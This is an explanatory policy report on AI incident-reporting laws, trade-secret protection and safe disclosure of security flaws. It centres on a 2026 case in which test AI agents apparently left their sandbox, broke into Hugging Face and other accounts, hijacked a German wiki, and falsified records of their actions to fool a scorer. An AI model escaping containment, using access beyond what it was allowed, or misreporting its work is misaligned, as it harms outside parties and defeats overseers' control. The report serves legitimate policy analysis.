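The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If the incident continues, the company must update the office at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies have more time to report a death than a stolen file, possibly because a breach or a power failure can spread while officials wait, and because it often takes longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

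Because the definitions differ, a signatory would have to tell the AI Office about the stolen weights in the earlier example within five days, even if nobody had been hurt, while none of the three states would require a report. SB 53 covers internal use better, however. The AI Act's duties generally depend on a company putting its model on the European market, so they may not apply to a model that a developer in California uses only internally.

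The Commission gave signatories a year to adjust, during which it promised to treat those that fell short as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times the American maximum for one violation. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can request documents without announcing that it has done so, so published fines would be a poor guide to how actively it enforces the Act.

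### The four sets of rules compared

The deadlines, recipients and contents below are for incident reports.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | General-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 operations |
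| Trigger | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or rights; disrupted infrastructure; serious cyber breach |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Two to 15 days for signatories; otherwise "without undue delay" |
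| Recipient | Cal OES; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | Same | Date, reason it qualifies, short description | Harm, chain of events, the model's role, response and causes |
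| Publicity | Incident reports confidential; anonymised annual report; framework and release report public | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit | Incident and model reports confidential; summaries where needed; training-data summary public |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

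## Did disclosure rules cover the 2026 cases of models breaking into other companies' systems?

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it. The laws in New York and Illinois hadn't taken effect, and the EU's rules may have covered only one of the models involved. Most of what the public knows about this case and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta comes from voluntary statements, the victim, outside researchers and the press.

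### How the Hugging Face case became public

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from OpenAI's technical report, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
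| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
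| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company couldn't identify the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

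Once OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, it said so within about a day. But that public statement came more than seven weeks after the first sighting in late May. The people leading the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board that colleagues had already seen. OpenAI now says it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

OpenAI's first statement was incomplete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services during the same incident. The August report disclosed that the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

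The outside investigators were two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days in total at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

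Their report covers 26 June to 13 July, mostly the last week. It excludes the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated the problem and planned to fix it. It is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't establish who at OpenAI knew about the warnings in May and June or why they didn't stop the tests.

### The cases that followed

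OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to check its own records. An Anthropic employee told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Anthropic told the organisations and brought in an outside group to review the cases. Meta disclosed a testing incident by early August, and by the end of September Anthropic had reported a fourth case, according to Mascellino. Anthropic might never have found its cases without OpenAI's statement, which is some of the best evidence that this kind of disclosure helps other developers.

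OpenAI was less open about an episode that began in May. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September) reported that OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, into a message board. Outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by the agents. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. The company confirmed it only after the Reuters story (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Reuters later reported that another researcher had counted 18 more undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July.

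The wiki case may not have been a break-in, because the public can edit the site's pages. But the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. One security expert called this attempted hacking, a description OpenAI disputes.

### Which words in SB 53 exclude the case

At the hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the OpenAI case did not meet SB 53's threshold and that the disclosures had been voluntary. Snow didn't say which part of the definition the case failed to meet. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three clearly don't fit the case.

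| What SB 53 counts | What happened | Why it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights that kills or injures someone | OpenAI's account mentions no theft of weights | No death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | AI agents carried out a cyberattack that no human directed | Far short of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that kills or injures someone | Agents left their test environment and attacked another company | No death or injury |
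| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents altered records of their own actions | Possibly the exception for evaluations |

The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require anyone to be harmed. It has an exception for deception during a test designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that isn't certain, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking and nobody had asked the agents to falsify their records.

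OpenAI would still have had two reasonable arguments against reporting. The first is that the deception may not have been "against the frontier developer". The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale, and concluded that these were meant to fool an automatic scorer, not the staff. The second is that the deception didn't materially increase catastrophic risk, though this would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world.

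Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the law left "gaping holes". She described its test for loss of control as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under the law's actual text, a single injury would be enough, but the Hugging Face case doesn't meet that test either. One of Anthropic's cases involved a model that the company doesn't classify as a frontier model, so SB 53 might not have covered it even if someone had been hurt.

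Bauer-Kahan also thought the state had probably learned more from the voluntary statements than it would have under the law. She is probably right, because an SB 53 report needs only a short description and stays confidential, while OpenAI's technical report was public and 37 pages long.

### What the other laws would have required

The New York and Illinois laws both copy California's four kinds of incident, so OpenAI could have given the same reasons for not reporting if those laws had been in force in July. New York's original definition was broader. Mondaq describes it as covering events that suggested a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. Legislators narrowed it in March 2026, four months before the break-in.

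The EU's Code of Practice more plausibly covers the case, because it counts serious cybersecurity breaches even when no one is injured. But the AI Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and an internal research model that OpenAI never released did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, just before the break-in, also took part. If OpenAI was offering Sol in the EU by then, it probably had to report Sol's part in the incident. It could have argued, though, that the version under test, which had reduced safeguards, wasn't the one on the market.

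The next table assumes that each rule applied. It gives two deadlines for a first report under each rule, one counted from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, and the other from the alert on 27 June.

| Rule | Deadline counting from 20 July | Deadline counting from 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 4 August | 12 July |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 23 July | 30 June |
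| EU Code, five days for a cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 2 July |

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before every deadline in the middle column, so a duty to report the break-in would have changed little. Requiring a report of the earlier warning could have changed more, because under New York's deadline officials would have learned of it ten days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Under California's deadline, the report might not have arrived until the break-in was under way.

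It's unclear what officials would have done with an early report. Cal OES can't order a company to stop a test. The main benefit might have come inside OpenAI, because whoever reported the June alert to the state would have had to ask other teams what they had seen, and might have learned about the message board.

In the wiki case, OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. The Next Web notes that the Code has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm, which leaves only the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

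### Near misses and the problem of volume

A rule that requires disclosure only after harm has occurred comes too late to help anyone prevent that harm. The warnings of May and June were near misses, and none of the American laws covers near misses unless they fall into the narrow category of deception.

A very broad rule would produce too many false alarms. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 logs. If an automatic monitor wrongly flagged 1% of those runs and the company had to report every flag, officials would get about 1,410 false alarms, or 470 for each real case. Companies would send far fewer reports if they had to report only confirmed incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents across four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A small office could read 44 reports, although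 a legal duty to look for incidents would presumably turn up more.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

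The US now has separate reporting systems for serious and minor aviation events. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and of certain listed incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. Pilots and other staff can report anything else to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976 and receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. Its analysts screen the reports, remove names and warn about urgent hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

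AI regulators could copy the list of serious incidents fairly easily. Their version might include a model entering an outside system without permission, or reaching the internet from a test environment that should be closed. Developers should report these within 72 hours even if nobody was harmed, because a quarterly summary of the events in May and June might have reached the state only after the break-in. Lesser misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test, could go into the quarterly summaries that large developers already send to Cal OES.

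The voluntary half of aviation reporting would be harder to copy. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides that pilot among many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had reported. Waiving penalties is also harder to justify for a large company than for a pilot who made an honest mistake. One compromise would bar the state from using a near-miss report as evidence against the company but leave the company liable for any break-in.

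Any reporting system depends on somebody noticing the incident. OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face break-in for about a week, and outsiders discovered the wiki case. A reporting law would therefore work better if it also required developers to monitor their models during tests.

### Proposals to change the threshold

On 21 August, OpenAI proposed amending California's SB 53 to cover models in training or evaluation. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to watch for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had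 opposed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, and supported SB 53 only after Governor Newsom signed it.

The word "could" is useful because it covers near misses. But the wording that Engadget quotes requires developers to monitor their models and doesn't mention reporting their findings to the state. It also probably excludes the wiki case, since editing a public page doesn't necessarily bypass any security or expose anything confidential.

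State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face case. The bill's text supports him. It would have required developers to report an incident to the attorney general within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own without a user's request or because its controls critically failed. OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased, but the lack of injuries wouldn't have excused it from reporting. Even if the bill had covered the break-in, it might not have prevented it.

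Cal OES replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a sound objection to requiring reports of every incident, but it doesn't explain why a company shouldn't have to report an attack that its own AI agents carried out without human direction. Newsom's office said that SB 53 was designed to be updated.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the break-in. SB 53 may still matter, since it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks even when an incident isn't reportable. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states have asked the company to preserve documents. These inquiries could establish what OpenAI knew in May and June, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine.

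## How do disclosure rules protect trade secrets?

State officials investigating the Hugging Face break-in may obtain training records and test logs that OpenAI's competitors would want to read. Developers also worry about revealing such information whenever they file or publish a report. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. Once published, it permanently loses that status. Disclosure laws therefore let developers withhold some information, but a developer could use this permission to hide a dangerous test result or the fact that it never ran a test.

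### What developers fear losing

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has described in unusual detail what it wants to keep secret, because it is suing California over a law on training data. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it lists the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. SoylentNews' *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care about where AI training data* quotes its example: if OpenAI learned that xAI was training on an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI "would almost certainly acquire that dataset".

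The same motion notes that xAI voluntarily publishes the results of its tests, including those for political bias. xAI seems to consider its data much more useful to rivals than its scores. The ranks below (1 is highest) extend that comparison to other information, but they are rough judgements, and others might order the middle rows differently.

| Information | Commercial value | Usefulness for judging risk | Reason |
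|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 1 | 4 | Rivals could copy them; testers can often measure the resulting behaviour directly |
| Data sources | 2 | 5 | Rivals could buy the same data; they matter for risk mainly if the data teach a dangerous skill |
| Architecture | 3 | 6 | It saves rivals some experiments but reveals little about what the model will do |
| Release plans | 4 | 2 | Rivals could time their own launches; officials need to know who will get the model and when |
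| Computing power | 5 | 3 | Rivals can often estimate it; it is a rough guide to ability and determines which laws apply |
| Test results | 6 | 1 | Companies advertise good ones; they are the most direct evidence of danger |

The three most valuable secrets are also the least useful for judging risk, so a law can usually require developers to disclose evidence about risk without exposing them. One exception is training that rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor. Outsiders need to know about this because the model may have learned to hide its intentions. Bad test results are also commercially sensitive, but mostly because they would alarm customers.

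### What the laws keep confidential

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets or for security reasons. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

Reports to the state get broader protection. The law, as posted on Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports from California's Public Records Act. The exemption covers the whole report, so the state can refuse a journalist's request for an incident report even if the report contains no trade secrets. Officials may forward incident reports to the legislature or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

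If a federal agency received such a report, anyone could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from outside the government. Courts used to ask whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether that assurance is required.

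An embarrassing safety result can easily meet this test, because companies keep those private too. A 2016 amendment still requires agencies to foresee some harm from release before withholding information, but courts disagree about how this applies to company information. Exemption 4 may not cover results that CAISI produces itself, unless they reveal information the developer supplied.

Executive Order 14409 promises confidentiality terms to developers that share covered models, but they can't sue under the order if officials break those terms. According to the text published by the Federal Register, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that wants compensation for a leak would therefore be wise to get a signed contract. The federal Trade Secrets Act gives developers some protection, since an official who reveals a company's secrets without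 legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. The article makes exceptions, for example for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Under a separate regulation, the Commission can refuse a request for documents to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure, a balancing test that Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act does not include.

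### When does disclosure take property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about them. The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025).

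| Data submitted | What pesticide law provided at the time | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 1978 | Publication of health, safety and environmental data | No |

For the last period, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit its data in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides. The 1978 law still protected manufacturing processes, so Congress had in effect separated the information the public needed to judge a pesticide's risks from the information rivals needed to make it.

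*Stolfi* concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain certain price increases and lets the state publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to rule that every such publication would be a taking. It compared the drug companies to Monsanto after 1978. It also thought companies can expect less secrecy for health and safety information, because governments have long required companies to disclose it.

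AI companies can argue that their position differs from that of drug and pesticide makers. Governments have regulated those products for generations, while xAI began building models in 2023, before California's legislators had introduced the training-data bill. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a benefit the government could grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. But the Court distinguished that demand from requiring safety information about hazardous products. A takings case might therefore depend on whether judges think a frontier model is more like a hazardous product, such as a pesticide, or an ordinary one, such as raisins. The comparison with pesticides looks reasonable for a model that can break into computer systems.

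### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to systems released since 2022. xAI sued to block it on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without payment, forced it to speak, and was so vague that the company couldn't tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

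Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to suspend the law during the case. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted on the takings claim that datasets and details about them "could be trade secrets", but found xAI's claims too abstract. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. That doesn't prove the law is harmless, because their summaries may have been too general to help anyone. xAI had also posted a limited disclosure that it said revealed no secrets, but it feared that California would demand more.

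The free-speech claim did better. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests courts choose among when a law requires a company to make certain statements.

| Test | Where it applies | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate the content of speech | Be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
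| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | Directly advance a substantial interest, and go no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | Be reasonably related to a substantial interest, without an undue burden; most laws survive |

Bernal applied the middle test. He thought the summaries could help customers compare models and said it "strains credulity" to suggest no consumer could use them. But he found it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim.

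In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) argues for the lenient *Zauderer* test and compares the summaries to ingredient labels. The law doesn't require anyone to hand over datasets or source code. The comparison doesn't entirely help California, because xAI cites a 2002 decision in which another appeals court ruled that a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients was an unconstitutional taking and blocked it. That court required more than a possible benefit to justify a state destroying valuable secrets.

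xAI appealed. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited the court's decisions upholding drug-pricing and climate disclosures. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that they had not published a decision by 28 November.

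The Supreme Court could still change the law that those judges rely on. In June it asked for the federal government's views on the drug companies' appeal in the Oregon case, in which xAI has filed a brief. Morgan (2026), an opponent of the Oregon law, says in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court goes on to hear roughly 70–75% of cases in which it asks for the government's views. One question in the appeal, listed in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, is whether companies in highly regulated industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret. If drug companies can have that expectation, AI companies probably can too.

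### What the cases imply for safety disclosures

Safety disclosures seem easier to defend against a takings claim than training-data summaries do. SB 53 lets developers redact their trade secrets, while AB 2013 has no comparable provision. A confidential report to the state also leaves a secret intact unless somebody leaks it. And SB 53 mainly requires the kind of information, such as the results of risk assessments, that the Ninth Circuit thought companies could least expect to keep secret.

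Free speech may be a bigger problem. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because the businesses had to "opine on" harmful content. It also blocked a law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. The amount of training data is a fact, whereas summarising catastrophic risk involves judgement about a disputed subject.

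California has a good legal defense for its safety framework requirement. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own approach and describe it in its own words, and the court in the social media case suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing policies. Legislators could reduce the legal risk further by requiring numbers, such as how often a model completed a hacking task. But readers may not know whether a given number is alarming, so a law that required only facts would be safer in court but less informative.

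### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Developers can fairly argue that they would invest less in finding good data or better training methods if rivals could copy them immediately. They also have reason to tell more to officials who can keep it confidential, as Anthropic did when it gave government testers a list of known flaws. Both arguments justify protecting particular details, but not withholding a whole safety report.

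Suppose Aspen, the invented developer with the stricter framework, writes in a release report: "The model completed the hacking task in 40 of 1,000 trials. We then trained it on 12,000 transcripts licensed from a security company, and it succeeded in six."

The source and number of the transcripts could be trade secrets. Neither the results nor the number of trials could help a rival build anything, but readers need both. A model that succeeds 4% of the time would probably fail ten trials in a row, so a company that ran only ten might report that the model never succeeded. If Aspen redacted both sentences, readers wouldn't know that it had run a test.

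Oregon's experience suggests that officials may never check trade secret claims. According to the district court's opinion in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, drug companies had filed 1,112 reports by May 2020 and claimed 4,865 trade secrets in them, more than four per report. Three months later, the state hadn't made a final decision on any claim by a member of the drug industry's association. By the 2025 appeal, it still hadn't published anything that a company claimed as a trade secret. Many of the claims may have been valid, and the lawsuit may have made officials cautious, but without review, any invalid claims would also have kept information from the public.

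### Checking redactions

The easiest remedy is to require developers to give a reason for each redaction. SB 53 already requires something close to this, but a developer could write "trade secret" every time. A specific reason, such as "size of a licensed dataset", would be more useful because readers could judge whether that information matters for safety. Specific reasons take longer to write and can occasionally hint at the secret.

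Regulators could also receive unredacted copies. SB 53 requires developers to keep the originals but not to send them to Cal OES, so officials see the same redactions as everyone else. But each extra copy gives thieves another target. Officials could instead read the originals at the developer's offices, a condition Illinois will let developers impose on auditors. Reading on site would make theft harder, but officials would also find it harder to compare companies or return to a document later.

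Somebody still has to judge whether redactions are justified. At two hours per claim, Oregon's 4,865 claims would take one person more than five years. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, so the work would be more manageable. If six developers each published ten reports a year with 20 redactions in each, reviewing them all would take about 2,400 hours a year, or slightly more than one full-time job. The reviewer could also check a random sample. If a fifth of a company's redactions were unjustified, a sample of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Illinois's auditors will see unredacted documents from 2028, so legislators could ask them to review the redactions. The auditors would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a real secret. A company that chooses its own auditor may also get a lenient one.

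A release date has little value to rivals after the launch, and details of computing power become less sensitive once newer models appear. A law could therefore require each kind of information to be published by a set date unless the developer justified keeping it redacted for longer. Test results are poorly suited to long delays because people need them when deciding whether to use the model.

An official who has read several developers' training plans would be a valuable hire for another developer. The Trade Secrets Act's wording seems to cover only serving officials. Other laws forbid former officials to use stolen secrets, but it can be hard to prove that a new employer received any. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed xAI's suit over its former employees because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used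 xAI's confidential information.

Governments could give each official access only to the files they need, and make those who see the most sensitive files wait before joining a rival developer. A long wait would deter experts whom the agencies already struggle to recruit, unless the government paid them during it. Six months might be a reasonable compromise. By then most release plans would be out of date, though a training method that rivals hadn't discovered could still be very valuable.

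## How much detail can be published without helping attackers?

California's SB 53 lets developers redact details for security reasons. Attackers can use a description of a weakness until someone fixes the weakness, but a developer can usually publish part of the description.

### Five grades of detail

Suppose that publishers let early readers discuss unreleased novels with Heron 2, the invented model that isn't supposed to give away endings. A tester finds that it reveals them if a reader asks for a crossword, and a spoiler website wants to know how. The table lists what the developer could publish, from least to most useful to the website.

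| Grade | What the developer publishes | Publisher (customer) | Regulator | Another developer | Spoiler website (attacker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The safeguard on endings has a flaw | Can hold back its most valuable novels | Knows to ask questions | Has a reason to test its own model | Knows that a search could succeed |
| Class | Changing the format of a request gets round it | Learns little more | Can spot similar reports | Knows what to test | Can skip most other tricks |
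| Severity | It reveals 90% of endings | Can decide whether to stop using Heron | Can judge the urgency | Can set priorities | Knows that the search is worth the trouble |
| Conditions | It happens when readers ask for puzzles in the phone app | Can switch off the phone app | Can check that the developer has warned affected customers | Can test puzzles first | Needs only a few attempts |
| Working method | The exact request | Can check that a repair works | Can retest the safeguard | Can reproduce the flaw | Can copy it immediately |

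Published details can quickly reduce an attacker's work. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has 1,000 tricks to try and the developer bans an account after 20 suspicious requests, so the attacker may need 50 accounts. If knowing the class of trick that works leaves 50 to try, the attacker needs at most three accounts. If also knowing the conditions under which it works leaves five, one account is enough.

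The conditions are the hardest grade to decide on, because they also help customers most. A publisher that knows about the phone app can protect its novels without waiting for a repair. The developer could tell its customers privately, which might work with 30 publishers but not with a million members of the public. Whether to publish the working method is easier to decide, since few people need it except those testing the repair.

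### Releasing details in stages

A developer can publish little detail at first and add more as the danger falls. Anthropic does this in its public ledger of software flaws that its models have found. Before Anthropic notifies a program's maintainers of a flaw, the entry has only a date and a hash, a short string computed from the details. After notifying them, Anthropic adds the severity, and when the disclosure window closes, it adds the program's name and the class of flaw. It can safely publish the severity first because a high rating is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know which program to attack.

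Under its policy for reports from January 2027, Anthropic will also generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It had already held back its technical analysis of one flaw for some weeks after the patch, while explaining that attackers could use the flaw to forge security certificates and set up a convincing fake bank website.

Such delays achieve less now that AI models can work out a flaw from its patch. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model wrote working exploits when given only a flaw's CVE number and a reference to the code change that fixed it. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

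Developers also release dangerous capabilities in stages, which lets them tell the public how serious a capability is without giving everyone access to it. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, but Anthropic gave access only to launch partners such as Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. The company would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

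### Totals and outside readers

Developers can also publish totals. Maintainers can see from Anthropic's count of 5,087 reported flaws that they should expect a lot of work, but the count doesn't help anyone attack a particular program. This protection disappears when the numbers are small. A report of one critical flaw in one web browser would leave attackers with only a few programs to search.

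Readers can't easily check totals. Anthropic's November update lowered three of its figures, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates. Outside review of a sample can help. By April, security contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports on Mythos Preview's findings. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. That gives readers some reason to trust the ratings of thousands of flaws they can't see, although Anthropic hired the contractors.

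An outsider can also read the full text and tell the public whether the summary is fair. In November, Anthropic sent draft papers on cryptography to outside experts, whose Cryptography Incident Review Group published its own assessment when the papers came out. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. Readers still have to trust the reviewers instead of the developer, but that is an improvement if the reviewers have reputations to lose and can publish bad news.

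### How a hash proves that a finding existed

A cryptographic commitment lets people check a secret claim later without trusting a reviewer. Anthropic did use this method for flaws found by Mythos. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and exploits, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. By November, Anthropic's ledger contained 7,349 hashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure for the ledger:

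1. Anthropic describes the finding in a document with a fixed format, including the project, the location of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.
2. It runs the document through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns any text into a string of 128 characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string.
3. It publishes this string, the hash, and keeps the document secret.
4. It reports the flaw to the maintainers and waits for the disclosure window to close.
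5. It publishes the document.
6. Anyone can run the document through the same formula. If the result matches, Anthropic had exactly this document when it published the hash.

The method works because nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to write a different document with the same hash. Anthropic can't wait for someone else to announce a flaw and then pretend to have found it first.

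Until Anthropic reveals the secret files, a hash proves only that the company has committed to something. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could be empty. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time is better evidence of a date.

A dishonest company could also commit to many claims and reveal only those that proved correct. Anthropic makes this harder by never deleting a hash and by marking withdrawn entries. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers never learn what it contained.

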